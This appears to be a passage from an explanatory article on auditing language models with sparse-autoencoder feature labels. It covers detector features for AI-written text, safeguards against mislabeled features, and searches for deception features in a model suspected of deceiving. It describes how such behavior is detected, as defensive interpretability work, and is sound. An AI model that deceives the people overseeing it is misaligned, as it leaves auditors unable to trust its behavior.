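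They then had a language model rewrite documents to remove only what a label describes. If the label is right, the rewrite should change the detector's output by about as much as the feature contributes to it. The rank correlation between the change and the contribution was 0.80 or 0.81 for academic peer reviews and between 0.41 and 0.62 for a broad mixture of texts. The correlation was higher with the filter than without it in all six comparisons.

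Labels of this kind let an auditor question a decision. One feature responds to double colons after bold section headings, which occurred in 11 human peer reviews and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o. Someone accused of using AI could reasonably object that formatting is poor evidence. But Dugan and colleagues warn that their labels tend to be too broad. In an informal check, about half of a sample fitted almost perfectly and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A label can be too broad and still score highly, as with the "don't stop" neuron.

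### Safeguards

Fresh test inputs are the best protection against a false alarm. For a deception feature, an auditor could write lies, honest answers on the same subjects, and honest texts about lying. If the feature is also active on the last group, it probably represents the topic of lying. When a model without the suspected behavior is available, the auditor should run the same inputs through it too, which is how Taylor and colleagues discovered the misleading refusal feature.

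Steering with a feature before recommending a fix can show whether the fix will fail. This test needs a comparison with other features, because strong steering can change the output in ways unrelated to the label. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a panel of language models judged text steered with a randomly chosen feature to express "confusion" in six out of seven cases, but the steering had only made the text incoherent. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) raises the same concern about methods that use SAE features to stop models from revealing personal information, citing the strong results of partly random SAEs.

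To avoid naming the wrong cause, an auditor should look at both the inputs that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes. *Compositional Literary Primitives* describes three features that its authors had treated as representing emotions because of what activated them, but the features' promoted tokens suggested otherwise. The "excitement" feature promoted "festival", "concert" and "camping", and the "confusion" feature promoted "street", "city" and "sidewalk". Searching both kinds of label also misses less, because the behavior may appear in only one of a feature's labels.

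Checking neighboring features helps with both missed behavior and failed fixes. In the example with ten deception features, the three the search missed may have directions or activating texts similar to those of the seven it found. If several neighbors have the same effect, suppressing only one may not remove that effect. If a neighbor fits the evidence better, the auditor has chosen the wrong feature.

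A finding should include the feature's number, layer and SAE, along with some of its activating examples, including weak ones. Other people can then check whether the label fits and whether two studies used the same feature. This would make it easier to discover a wrong cause and would prevent confusion like that over feature 15354.

Finally, a labeler can leave a feature unlabeled when the evidence is poor. This reduces false alarms but can make a search miss more features. Suppose a score threshold removes 26 of the 33 wrong deception labels and 2 of the 7 right ones. The search then returns 12 features, 5 of them right, which raises the share of correct results from 18% to 42%. But it now misses five of the ten deception features instead of three. An auditor should therefore keep the unlabeled features in the list and examine any that are unusually active during the suspicious behavior.
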